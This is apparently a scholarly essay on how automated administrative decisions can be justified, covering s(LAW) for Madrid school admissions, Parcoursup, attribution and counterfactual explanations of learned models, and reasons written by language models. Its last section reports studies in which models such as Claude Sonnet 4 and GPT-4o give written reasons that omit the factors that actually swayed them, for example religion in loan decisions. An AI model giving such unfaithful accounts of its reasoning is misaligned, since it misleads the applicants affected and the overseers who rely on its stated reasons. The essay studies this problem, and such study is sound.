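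s(LAW) does not yet cover the points used to rank applicants, which its developers leave for future work. This is a serious gap, because many refusals at a popular school would be due to competition. If 150 pupils meet the requirements for 100 places, s(LAW) can justify the conclusion that each of them may have a place, but it can't explain why one pupil ranked 101st.

Proximity normally means living or working in the school's district. In a case of force majeure, such as a storm that makes a school unusable, the authority may move pupils to a school in another district. Under EU case law, force majeure requires abnormal and unforeseeable circumstances outside a party's control, whose consequences that party could not have avoided with all due care. The regulations don't list the events that qualify. Arias and colleagues therefore encode force majeure with a circular pair of rules, like the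 heating and travel supplements in the earlier example:

```
forceMajeure   ← ∼noForceMajeure
noForceMajeure ← ∼forceMajeure
```

This produces two possible outcomes, one with force majeure and one without. Student 3 comes from a large family and has the English certificate, but she lives outside the district and has no sibling at the school. The program can print its justification in ordinary language. Abridged and reworded, the one for her place runs:

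```
Student 3 may have a place, because
    she meets a common requirement: a large family
    she meets a specific requirement: the school counts as near, because
        we assume force majeure
    no exception applies, because
        she has the English certificate for her year
```

If the official rules out force majeure, no justification for the place remains. This is useful because she and the pupil can both see the one legal judgement on which the case depends. But the program gives no reason for or against finding force majeure. An encoder could break its definition into separate conditions, so that the official would have to say whether the storm was abnormal, unforeseeable and so on. That would make her reasoning easier to check, though "abnormal" still calls for judgement. The assumption should also stay visible. The summary of results by Arias and colleagues records a "yes" for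 student 3 and mentions the assumption only in a footnote.

They represent a school's discretion in much the same way. A school may add a criterion if it serves the purpose of the law and is not unlawful. In their example, one school favours foreign pupils and another favours a particular ethnic group. They encode both criteria as promoting diversity, but the ethnic one also as racial discrimination. Student 5, who is foreign, may therefore obtain a place, while Student 6, who belongs to the ethnic group, may not. The justification for her refusal includes the racial discrimination.

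The program accepts the preference for foreign pupils partly because nobody has listed it as discrimination by sex, race or religion. A lawyer might want a stronger justification. The encoding also attaches the choice to each pupil separately, so a school could apply its criterion to one foreign pupil and ignore it for the next. Arias and colleagues say that equality is among the principles a judge can enforce. Whoever encodes the rules could respect it by making the school adopt or reject a criterion once, for all applicants.

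Even with these repairs, a list of lawful options contains no reason for choosing one of them. For student 5, the program finds one outcome in which the school applies its criterion and another in which it doesn't. The graph for the first outcome shows that admission is lawful. If the school refuses her, a graph for the second will show only that the school did not apply the criterion.

Arias and colleagues don't regard this as a defect. In their account of Spanish law, a judge can check whether the right body made the decision, followed the procedure, pursued the law's purpose and got the facts right. The judge can't ask why the body preferred option A to option B, because the two are equally valid. Arias and colleagues want s(LAW) to check the regulated part of a decision and present the remaining options to the competent body, which then chooses. They also report that most Spanish legal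 scholars reject fully automated discretionary decisions.

This is a sensible division of labour, but it doesn't remove the need for reasons. Danish and German law require an authority to state the considerations behind its discretion, even where a court could not replace its choice with the court's own. The school would have to write those considerations itself, but it could do so once, when it adopts the criterion, and publish them. Individual decisions would then apply a fixed rule, which a graph can explain well, and families could object to the published reasons.

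### What the logic can express

In 2019 Marynissen listed several features that a legal system built on justification theory would need but the theory lacked. For example, its rules had no variables, so anyone encoding a rule about pupils had to repeat it for every pupil. A rule that compared each of 1,000 applicants with every other would need 999,000 copies.

The s(CASP) system has largely solved this problem in practice. The Madrid encoding needs only one set of rules for all pupils, and the program explains its conclusions without first writing out every copy of those rules. But it does this within answer set programming, so it doesn't supply the general theory for different branch evaluations that Marynissen wanted. Variables can also make explanations stranger. The explanation for refusing student 2, who has no English certificate, includes lines about an unnamed criterion that is neither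 the foreign-pupil one nor the ethnic one. The program has to rule out every possible criterion, but a parent would have no idea what these lines mean.

Marynissen also wanted operators for what is obligatory, permitted or prohibited, and for what is possible or necessary. An ordinary rule can't express a duty. Suppose a statute requires the authority to decide within eight weeks and the encoder writes

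```
decidedInTime ← application
```

If a duty to meet deadlines is encoded as an ordinary rule, the system would conclude that the authority met every deadline. The encoding must be able to represent both that the duty existed and that the authority broke it. An encoder can treat "deadlineMissed" as an ordinary fact, which may be enough for a simple benefit. In s(LAW), the "may" in "may obtain a school place" comes from the sentence template and has no logical meaning of its own. The police data system from Toulouse labels whole rules as permissions, prohibitions or obligations and combines them by fixed conventions. That covers some of what Marynissen had in mind. An operator for duties would be more flexible, because a rule could also use a duty as one of its conditions.

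Any extension would also need its own proof of consistency. Marynissen's later general conditions make this easier for finite sets of rules, but they don't by themselves provide a logic of duties. The extension would have to handle addition too, because a ranking by points depends on totals. Marynissen mentions that nesting one set of rules inside another can handle sums and counts, but someone would still have to turn the nested graph into an explanation a family could follow.

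### When the applicant rejects the criteria

An applicant may understand a refusal and accept that it is lawful, but still think the criteria are wrong. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in French university admissions. It uses "justification" to mean reasons that the person affected can accept as legitimate, which is broader than legal justification.

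The paper takes the idea of acceptance from Chaïm Perelman, a legal theorist who judged arguments by whether they win the audience's reasoned agreement. It derives four ways to justify a decision from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of social action, and finds that all four fail in the French system.

| Model | What it appeals to | What happens in French admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Sound scientific method | Support staff explain the algorithm, while applicants want advice on which courses to choose |
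| Norm-oriented | Compliance with legal or moral norms | The ministry points to the law, while applicants believe that good students deserve their preferred course |
| Expressive | Values that the recipient shares | The ministry values efficient matching, while families feel that nobody considered their child as a person |
| Communicative | An open exchange of arguments | Applicants usually get a standard reply and no real discussion |

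Parcoursup, the national platform for first-year places, has been in use since 2018. It replaced a system that often drew lots between equally good candidates for crowded subjects, a practice that the Conseil d'État pointed out in December 2017 had no legal basis. Parcoursup matches applicants to courses with the Gale-Shapley algorithm, which is designed so that no applicant and course would both prefer each other to the matches they got. University departments apply their own academic criteria, some by hand and others with local software.

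The platform's part in a refusal would fit into a very small graph:

```
refused ← courseFull, rankedBelowLastAdmitted
```

Even if both conditions are true and the account of the algorithm is accurate, the applicant still wants to know why the department ranked her so low, and whether it should have given more weight to her motivation. The properties of the matching algorithm are irrelevant to these questions. Tajouri and colleagues quote the head of a psychology department, who called selection by grades "more practical and more protective for teaching teams". That may be the real reason for the criterion, but few applicants would find it convincing.

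The regulations for admission to master's programmes reportedly forbid selection by grades, but the director of one law programme said that it happens in practice. Monmaster, the platform for these courses, then records that the rejected student's level was "satisfactory", while successful candidates were "excellent". A graph could correctly derive the refusal from these two labels, but it would not give the real reasons, because the labels would hide the grades that decided the outcome.

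Tajouri and colleagues rely mainly on other people's research, particularly a 2024 book by Allouch and Espagno-Abadie on challenges to Parcoursup. People who challenge a refusal are unlikely to be typical applicants. In a 2019 survey that Tajouri and colleagues cite, 27% of students considered the platform unfair, but this does not show how many applicants would reject a well-argued refusal.

The law doesn't require the applicant to agree with the reasons. Someone who thinks that only grades should count may reject every reason for giving a place to a pupil with lower grades, and the university can still have met its duty. Aiming for acceptance is also risky because, as Tajouri and colleagues recognise, an organisation may offer reasons it expects people to like and conceal the true ones. They imagine an employer that rejects everyone from outside a wealthy neighbourhood and claims to be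 supporting the local economy. Such a justification might persuade people because it is false. A graph built from the rules that ran makes such concealment harder, but the Monmaster labels show that it is still possible.

The objection is right that graphs can't provide a defence of the criteria. A department has to supply that itself, for example by explaining why it thinks school grades predict success in psychology better than a letter of motivation does. The graph would show an applicant which criterion led to her rejection, so that she knew which defence to read and dispute. A single department can receive between 500 and 1,000 requests a year for reconsideration or reasons, far more than its staff can answer individually. If graphs showed applicants which grades and rules the department had applied, lecturers might also have more time for those who think the rules themselves are wrong.

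## What explanations of learned models show

A learned model has no written rules to trace, so researchers have developed other ways to explain its results. Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the inputs that would have led to a different result. A minimal sufficient reason lists inputs that were enough to produce the actual result.

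Suppose an authority pays an allowance to residents on low incomes and uses a learned model to decide which claims to put on hold for checking. The developer fitted the model to old claims, some of which turned out to contain errors. It gives each claim a score:

```
score = 10 + 25·student + 15·moved + 5·lateForm
```

Each input is 1 if it applies to the applicant and 0 if it doesn't. "Moved" means she changed her address in the last six months. The authority holds every claim that scores 45 or more. The applicant is a student who moved recently and filed on time, so she scores 50 and gets no money for now. Real models are usually much more complicated, but anyone can check the explanations of this one by hand.

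### Three explanations of one hold

SHAP, the best-known attribution tool, is based on Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the formula for the attribution of an input j:

```
φ(j) = Σ  |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!  ·  [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]
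       over all sets S of inputs that do not contain j
```

Here d is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the population. The difference in square brackets is what fixing j adds to the average score once the inputs in S are fixed. The fraction weights these differences so that φ(j) is their average over every order in which the inputs could be fixed.

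If 20% of applicants are students, 40% have moved and 20% file late, the average score is 22. Fixing the inputs one at a time leads from there to the applicant's 50:

| Inputs fixed at her values | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | |
| student | 42 | +20 |
| student, moved | 51 | +9 |
| student, moved, lateForm | 50 | −1 |

This model adds up its inputs, so each input changes the score by the same amount whatever order the inputs are considered in, and the attributions are +20, +9 and −1. Günther and colleagues note that in such models an attribution is what the input contributes to this person's score minus what it contributes on average. Studying gives her 25 points and the average applicant 5, so its attribution is +20.

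According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), once someone has chosen v and the baseline, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with certain desirable properties. That choice can change the explanation considerably. If the authority compared the applicant with people in a university town where 80% of applicants are students, the average score would be 37 and the attributions would be +5, +9 and −1. The move would then appear to be the main factor, although the model and the applicant are the same.

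She would learn from a counterfactual explanation that without the move she would have scored 35 and the authority would have paid her. She could equally learn that she would have scored 25 if she were not a student. Each counterfactual changes one fact, so the choice between them depends on how the developer measures the size of a change. Neither is much use as advice, since she can't undo the move and would be foolish to leave university to get her claim released. She can only wait until six months have passed.

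*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) also describes semi-factual explanations, which identify facts that could have been different without changing the outcome. For example, if the applicant had filed late, her score would have been 55 and the authority would still have held the claim.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a minimal sufficient reason, which it calls an abductive explanation. This is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the result whatever the other inputs are, and from which no input can be removed without losing that guarantee. The only such explanation for this hold is {student, moved}. Anyone with both characteristics scores at least 50, while a student who hasn't moved scores at most 40 and a non-student at most 30. The Belgian notaries' program does the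 same calculation using the encoded law instead of the model.

The minimal sufficient reason omits the filing date because no applicant's hold depends on it. The filing date's attribution of −1 suggests that filing on time helped her slightly, which is true of her score but not of the decision.

### The missing legal ground

All three explanations are true of the model. A letter based on them would let the applicant see which facts mattered and check whether the authority had them right. But none of them shows that moving house is a lawful ground for withholding an allowance. The statute makes the allowance conditional on residence and low income, and does not mention moving. The model adds 15 points for a move because errors and moves tended to occur together in old claims.

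Górski (2026) makes a similar objection to technical explanations of credit scores in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*. He compares the score to an expert's opinion in court. A Polish court may rely on an expert, but it can't justify its decision just by saying that an expert has decided. A lender that relies on a score should likewise set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and the argument that connects them. Otherwise the right to an explanation becomes what Górski calls a "regulatory fiction", a duty that lenders fulfil on paper without helping the borrower.

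Górski's proposed remedy would not be enough for a public authority. He favours explanations that leave out the model's exact workings and focus on how the score fits into the decision procedure. That may suit a borrower who wants to know what to do next. But a public authority has to give the actual grounds for its decision, and if the 15 points for moving put the claim on hold, its explanation has to include them.

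For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal scholars assessed explanations of automated decisions in a questionnaire and follow-up interviews. The study found problems with the explanations' clarity, content and usefulness to people exercising their rights. It could not conclude that any of the explanation methods complied with the GDPR, which, unlike administrative law, does not require an explanation to state the statutory ground for a decision.

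Explanations of this kind are better at exposing an unlawful ground than at establishing a lawful one. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, as Prajescu and Confalonieri recount, the tax authorities used a model that was twice as likely to flag people as possible fraudsters if they had dual nationality. An attribution with a large positive entry for nationality would have given a parent strong evidence of discrimination.

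The absence of such an entry proves much less, because a model can pick up a characteristic indirectly. Cickovic and Serafino, in *Explainability in machine learning*, cite the Apple Card case of 2019, in which women appeared to get lower credit limits than comparable men although gender was not an explicit input. In the allowance model, "moved" might partly stand in for having recently arrived from abroad, but the applicant would see only +9 for moving.

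### A learned decision tree

It might seem that the problem is the form of the explanation, because a score isn't a rule. But some learned models do have the form of rules. A decision tree asks a series of questions, each of which the learning algorithm selects because it separates the old claims well, in this case those with errors from those without. Suppose the authority replaces its score with this learned tree:

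```
student?
   no  → pay
   yes → moved?
            no  → pay
            yes → hold
```

The path that leads to the applicant's hold translates directly into a rule, and the other paths give the rules for payment:

```
hold  ← student, moved
∼hold ← ∼student
∼hold ← ∼moved
```

These rules are complementary, so they can never support both a hold and a payment for the same person. The graph for the hold has no flaws as a justification graph. It ends in two true facts, "student" and "moved", and it is short, complete and faithful, because the tree reached its result through those two questions.

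Putting a learned decision tree in the form of a graph doesn't give it a legal ground. Someone who encodes a statute can label each rule with the provision it came from, but the tree's developer could only cite a dataset. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe the inputs of such models as measured properties that correlate with something the decision-maker wants to know but can't observe, which here is whether a claim contains an error.

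The distinction is older than current machine learning. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) notes that early expert systems explained a conclusion by listing the rules that led to it, and that critics still fault such explanations for lacking a rationale for each step. The tree's rationale for asking about a move would be a table of past error rates.

People can also write rules without legal authority, as Robodebt showed, but deleting such a rule brings the program closer to the law. Deleting every question in the tree that has no basis in the statute might leave no questions at all.

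The choice of conditions can also be partly accidental. Developers make many choices when they train a model, including arbitrary ones such as the number that starts a random process. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. A tree that checked for a new bank account instead of a move might predict errors just as well. With that tree, the applicant would get her money if she had kept her account.

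Freiesleben and colleagues suggest telling people how much such models disagree about them. Suppose a developer trains 100 equally good models, of which 70 would hold the applicant's claim and 30 would pay it. Whichever decision her data support, at least 30 of the models get it wrong. So unless the developer has a good reason to prefer the model in use, the chance that a model trained in this way is wrong about her is at least 30%. The old claims give no reason to prefer one of two equally accurate trees, whereas officials who disagree about what a statute means can argue about its wording and purpose, and a court can settle the question.

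For opaque models, some methods derive a rule after the model has produced its result. LORE, one of the methods Prajescu and Confalonieri describe, examines how a model's output responds to its inputs. It then derives a rule for the individual case and other rules for how the result could change. The applicant might again read that a student who has moved gets a hold. Such a rule has no more legal authority than the tree's, and it may not describe the model exactly.

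### Could a statute authorise the model?

A legislature could supply the missing authority by requiring a hold whenever the score reaches 45. The graph would then contain a rule with a provision behind it:

```
hold ← scoreAtLeast45
```

How much this helps depends on what the legislature enacts. If the statute contains the whole formula, moving house becomes a legal ground worth 15 points, and the authority can derive the hold from the statute step by step in its letter. The law already uses points this way, for instance to rank applicants for school places in Madrid. The authority would then be using a rule-based system, and it would no longer matter for the duty to give reasons that the weights came from data. The legislature would have to defend making students and people who move wait for their money, and a court might still find this discriminatory.

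A statute that merely authorised "a risk model approved by the minister" would achieve much less. It would allow the authority to use a score, but the reasons given to the applicant would end with the number 50, which is hardly better than "an exclusion applies". If the authority continued the graph below the score, the applicant would see the 15 points for moving, but the legislature would never have considered those points, and the next version of the model might replace them. The authority would still not meet the Italian Council of State's demand that a technical formula come with the legal rule behind it.

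Authorisation makes most sense if the legal condition is a prediction. Suppose the statute allows the authority to suspend payment when there is "a substantial risk of overpayment". The legal ground is then the risk, and correlations are relevant evidence of it. The applicant's move only helps to show that the risk exists. An attribution would be useful because she could see from it what evidence the authority relied on.

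The authority would still have to explain why a score of 50 amounts to a substantial risk. To do that, it needs to know how often claims with this score contain errors, which it can't learn from any of the three explanations. If only three in a hundred do, "substantial" would be hard to defend. The argument also supports at most a temporary hold. A final refusal depends on whether the applicant is a resident with a low income, and a high risk of error doesn't show that she fails either condition.

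### Training data as precedents

Another approach is to look for reasons in earlier decisions. *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* models how lawyers argue from past cases and uses that model to explain the outputs of learned models. In *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues develop a method of this kind further. They treat each row of the training data as a decided case and defend the model's result by comparing the new case with old ones.

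The method uses the theory of precedential constraint, which describes when a past case settles a new one. Each feature has a direction, meaning that higher values favour a particular outcome. In an example about predicting reoffending, more previous offences favour a judgement of high risk, while greater age favours low risk. Suppose the data contain a 45-year-old man with four previous offences whom someone judged to be high risk. A 40-year-old man with five must also count as high risk, because his case for that outcome is at least as strong in every respect.

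The precedent does not settle the case of a 50-year-old man with five previous offences, because his age counts in his favour. Someone defending a high-risk result could argue that the extra offence compensates for the difference in age. Van Woerkom and colleagues turn this into a formal debate. One side cites a precedent, and the other points out differences or cites a case with the opposite outcome. The first side may answer that some features compensate for others. They define an explanation as a strategy that wins the debate whatever the opponent replies.

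The defence's choice of starting precedent matters. Under the original definition, cases in three test datasets had an average of 82, 76 and 106 equally good precedents to cite, respectively. Van Woerkom and colleagues instead select the precedents with the fewest relevant differences and break ties by choosing those with the most identical values. This reduced the averages to 5.6, 2.1 and 2.6, though they consider their definition somewhat ad hoc.

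For the allowance, the authority might cite an earlier claim in which it held the payment of a student who had also moved and filed on time. Unlike the other explanations, this shows the applicant that the authority has treated someone like her in the same way. An authority with discretion can reasonably consider that kind of consistency.

But the data might also contain a student who had moved and filed late, and whom the authority paid. Late filing favours a hold, so the applicant has a stronger case for payment than that student had. One precedent now requires a hold and the other requires payment. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) works through a legal example with the same structure and finds that the facts alone can't settle the outcome. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) warns that it can be unrealistic to assume that real cases are free of such conflicts.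 In a legal system, one of the conflicting decisions may come from a higher court, but the rows in a dataset all have the same rank.

More basically, a row of training data isn't a precedent in the legal sense. A court's decision has authority because the court had the power to decide and gave reasons. A row contains only some features and a result. For the allowance model, the result might be that someone later found an error in the claim, which isn't a decision. If the authority had no legal ground for holding earlier claims, citing those claims would only show that it had made the same mistake before.

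The debate also can't establish that the authority gave its actual grounds. Its arguments depend on the old cases, the new case and the result, but not on how the model reached that result. Two models with completely different weights would get the same defence if both held the claim.

### How much an attribution reveals about the model

Even someone who only wants to know how the model works has to be careful with attributions, although some of the evidence is positive. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested six models that make decisions about texts and found that Shapley methods did clearly better on three measures of faithfulness than deleting one word at a time and observing the effect. In a description of a stroke patient, deleting any single word changed the output by less than 0.01, although the model relied on several words together. The Shapley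 methods ranked the main signs of a stroke first. For data in tables, however, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found that no attribution method was best under all conditions. It warns that choosing a method by reputation can produce explanations that sound plausible but are inaccurate.

Exact Shapley values can mislead too. Létoffé and colleagues show this with a small model that has two yes-or-no inputs and these outputs:

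| | Second input 1 | Second input 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First input 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First input 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

In one example, both inputs are 1 and the output is 1. Changing the second input leaves the output at 1, so only the first input matters. But if all four combinations of inputs are equally common, the average output is 0.75, and fixing the first input at 1 raises it to 1. Fixing the second input at 1 instead raises the average to 1.25, and then fixing the first lowers it to 1. The first input therefore adds 0.25 in one order and subtracts 0.25 in the other, so its attribution is zero, while the second input's attribution is 0.25. A person who relied on these attributions would dispute the second input, even though changing it can't change her result.

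SHAP values correctly describe how the output departs from the average, which is all they are meant to do, but a person who wants to contest a decision needs to know which facts it depended on.

Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but changing v(S) to 1 if the inputs in S are sufficient for the result and 0 if they aren't. In the allowance model, "student" and "moved" would then get one half each and the filing date zero. They compared their tool's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The average ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises. They conclude that the two tools' results are essentially unrelated, which seems too strong given the higher figures. For complex models, their own tool checks sufficiency only within a sample of cases, so someone outside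 the sample might share a set of inputs that passed the check and still get a different result.

Günther and colleagues prove a more general limit. They call an explanation informative if it lets the recipient rule out more of the ways the model might treat other cases than the prediction alone does. SHAP is informative for decision trees with a known maximum number of successive questions. It isn't informative for trees without a maximum, because such a tree can behave differently in almost every other case and still produce the same attributions for a given person. Collecting the explanations given to many people doesn't solve the problem.

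The applicant knows the formula, so she can work out that she would have scored 35 without the move. She could not do so if the authority gave her only the attributions +20, +9 and −1, since a different model could produce the same three numbers and hold her claim even if she had not moved. The result concerns what she can know for certain, and Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could support probable conclusions. Still, it is a good argument for using simple models in administration and disclosing how simple they are. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that it also helps to know whether the explanation stays nearly the same for people with similar data.

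Counterfactuals can avoid this limit. If the authority gives the closest case with a different result, the applicant knows that every case closer to hers than that one has the same result as hers. In practice, programs usually search for a close case without guaranteeing that it is the closest, so she can't draw this conclusion.

An attribution also doesn't show that an input is a good predictor. *Feature salience* (2026) disputes the widespread assumption that strongly attributed features are informative for the task. An authority would need to study the claims themselves before using the +9 as evidence that moving increases the risk of error.

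People may misunderstand even a correct explanation. In the experiment reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants used explanations in the style of feature attributions to predict an AI's decisions. They did worse when the explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct. But only 14 of the 51 people who saw fully correct explanations could name the feature that the AI used, and several participants named the wrong feature even though they predicted the AI's decisions accurately.

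### Evidence that could overturn the hold

The applicant may care less about understanding the model than about showing that it is wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues examine whether common types of explanation can help her show this. A counterfactual might show that someone with almost identical data would have been paid. If two people this similar should get the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them, but the explanation doesn't reveal which. They prove similar results for LIME, which approximates a model near one case with a simple formula, and for Anchors, which looks for a rule that nearly always preserves the result. At best, each reveals an error somewhere near the applicant's case. Most models make errors somewhere, so this is weak evidence against a particular decision.

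Freiesleben and colleagues identify three stronger kinds of evidence. One is disagreement among equally good models, as when she would be paid under 30 out of 100 of them. Another is incorrect data. If she actually moved two years ago and the register has the wrong date, her correct score is 35 and the authority's own model supports paying her. The third is relevant information the model doesn't use, such as a landlord's confirmation of her new address. They therefore want people to be able to see their data, try other inputs and submit further evidence. They say the GDPR arguably gives people rights to this already, but acknowledge that it could be expensive for the decision-maker.

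Their test for a wrong decision is whether it fails the decision-maker's own aim, such as a bank's aim of lending to people who will repay. A public authority must also comply with the statute. The applicant can still object that no provision allows the authority to withhold her allowance because she moved, even if her data are correct, all 100 models would put her claim on hold and she has nothing to add.

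## When a language model writes the reasons

A language model is software that learns from large amounts of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. If an authority gives a current model the statute and the applicant's file, the model can write a refusal letter that cites a provision, states the facts and connects the two in ordinary language. An applicant would learn far more from this letter than from a score of 50. *Vavilov and Generative AI*, an article in the Alberta Law Review, points out that earlier scholarship, law and policy assumed AI could not give reasons. In recent experiments, however, models given the parties' submissions and the relevant legal materials produced persuasive, legally grounded reasons. The article examines whether such reasons could meet Canada's *Vavilov* standard, which requires reasons to be transparent and intelligible to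 the person affected.

Even so, the letter may not state the actual basis of the decision. The risk depends on whether the model decided the case itself, is explaining another system's decision, or is drafting reasons for an official who made the decision.

### When the model makes the decision

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An authority could keep this text as its reasons or have the model turn it into a letter. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), faithfulness requires the case file to influence the answer through the written steps. If the file affects the answer directly, the steps can look convincing even if they had no effect on the answer.

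In one common test, researchers add a hint to the question and check whether the model mentions using it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models revealed the hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites an evaluation of 12 models with downloadable weights that found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. In earlier tests, reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026), researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the reasoning's influence on the answer varied substantially by task. An authority therefore can't rely on a general figure for a model and would have to test the model on the kind of decision the authority makes.

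In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to administrative decisions. Seven models screened job candidates and decided on loan and student admission applications. For each task, another language model read 30 files and proposed facts that might influence the decisions. The researchers made two versions of each file that differed in one of these facts, and compared the decisions. They counted a fact as a hidden influence if its effect was statistically significant and the deciding model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

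Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, and its stated reason was that the debt was too high relative to income. It approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In hiring, several models also favoured women or people with names associated with Black Americans, mostly by three to five points.

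Either loan letter would look adequate by itself. The debt is real and a proper ground for refusing a loan. An applicant would discover the problem only by comparing her letter with one written for someone identical except for religion.

These models date from 2025, and they often cited the facts that influenced them. Of the combinations of model and fact in the study's tables that did not count as hidden influences, 83% were ruled out because the model had mentioned the fact. But asking a model about its principles is no substitute for testing it. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) tested older models on immigration decisions. The models stated that gender should not matter, but their choices slightly favoured women.

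A correct answer does not show that the reasoning behind it was faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent association between correctness and faithfulness. It also found that models' final answers were less faithful to their reasoning when the models were less certain of those answers. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the task. Written steps may therefore be more reliable for a long benefit calculation than for a close judgement, such as whether a child's illness is serious.

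### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* uses gradients, which measure how much the answer would shift if parts of the text changed very slightly. Comparing the answer's dependence on the original question with its dependence on the written steps can show when the model bypassed those steps. This method requires access to the model's internals, which a vendor may not give an authority. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* avoids this need by testing 16 leading models from the outside, measuring whether each written step is necessary and sufficient for the answer.

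Neither approach would settle whether the stated reasons are the actual ones. Suppose the applicant's religion changes how the model writes about her debt, and that text then determines the answer. The decision depends on the written reasoning, as the test requires, but the reasoning never mentions religion. An internal test can show that a text had no effect on the answer, but it is much harder to show that a text is complete, because somebody has to suspect religion before looking for its influence.

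*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that models can go on writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Anything written after that point is a defence of a decision already made. An authority that finds this in a particular case has good evidence against the letter, but finding nothing rules out only one way the letter could be wrong.

### GPT-4o and 31 federal judges

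In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) compared what drives decisions with the written reasons for them. They repeated an experiment in which Spamann and Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide a war crimes appeal. The defendant had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the legal issue was whether such support is a crime only if it was "specifically directed" at the army's crimes.

The experiment varied the precedent, which was legally relevant, and the defendant's character, which was supposed to be irrelevant. Half the judges received a precedent that supported upholding the conviction, and half received one that supported overturning it. The defendant was either a remorseful man who had worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations.

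The judges were 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no statistically significant effect on them. GPT-4o was 22 points less likely to uphold the conviction when the precedent favoured overturning it, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. When the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time and the judges did so 40% of the time. Law students, who took part in a later version of the experiment, behaved more like GPT-4o than like the judges.

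Everyone also wrote a short explanation. The table shows how many of these mentioned each consideration.

| Consideration | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | 99% | 61% | 63% |
| Statute | 76% | 34% | 46% |
| Policy | 0% | 16% | 63% |
| Sympathy for the defendant | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The judges' explanations thus omitted the factor that influenced them most, and many cited a precedent that had no measurable effect on the group. GPT-4o's explanations matched its behaviour much better. Three judges wrote reasons that supported the outcome they had rejected, which GPT-4o never did.

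Two further results make GPT-4o's explanations look less trustworthy, because they show that its reasons and the factors affecting its decision could change independently. When Posner and Saran asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of deciding as a judge, the defendant's character did affect its answers, but its explanations still never mentioned sympathy. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, who takes social and practical consequences into account, it upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction as before but justified the outcome with those consequences.

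The comparison has other limits. GPT-4o could not process all the documents at once, so it worked from summaries of the trial judgment and precedent. Posner and Saran think the summaries may have removed subtle cues about the defendant. They also tested newer models, and four of the eight runs with full documents showed some effect of sympathy, one of them in the reverse direction. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest of these models, showed none.

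Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is probably a worse judge than professional judges, because if it were better, law students would have to be better too. That argument is less convincing for bound decisions, where an authority should not favour applicants because it finds them sympathetic.

### When the model explains another system's decision

In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, Pasquale and Malgieri (2024) consider a hypothetical system for US disability benefits that would score each claim by how closely its wording resembles that of past successful claims. As the system became more complex, there might be nobody who could explain a particular score. The agency could then ask a language model, tuned on past written decisions, to write an opinion supporting the result.

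They argue against using a language model to write the reasons. The law requires someone to identify the grounds for the decision, and in their view software that predicts the next word can't do this reliably because it doesn't understand the text. GPT-4o's consistent use of precedent makes this general argument less persuasive than it was in 2024. But a simpler objection remains. The language model has no information about why the scoring system produced the score, so it can only construct a ground that would have been enough to justify the decision. A caseworker writing the letter without access to the scoring system would have the same problem.

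Pasquale and Malgieri would allow such scoring to speed up awards without written reasons. In one year's group of about a million disability applicants, 36% succeeded at first and 59% eventually did, so more than 200,000 people probably waited for benefits they were entitled to. Speeding up awards is a good use of an opaque system because authorities often need not give reasons for awards, and anyone the system doesn't select would still go through the ordinary procedure.

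*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested 20 language models on explaining refusals made by systems that apply explicit rules. The models wrote 141,750 explanations of refused requests from seven such systems. Four control access to documents or computing resources, and three encode US rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid. In the main test, the models saw the request, the refusal and the rules.

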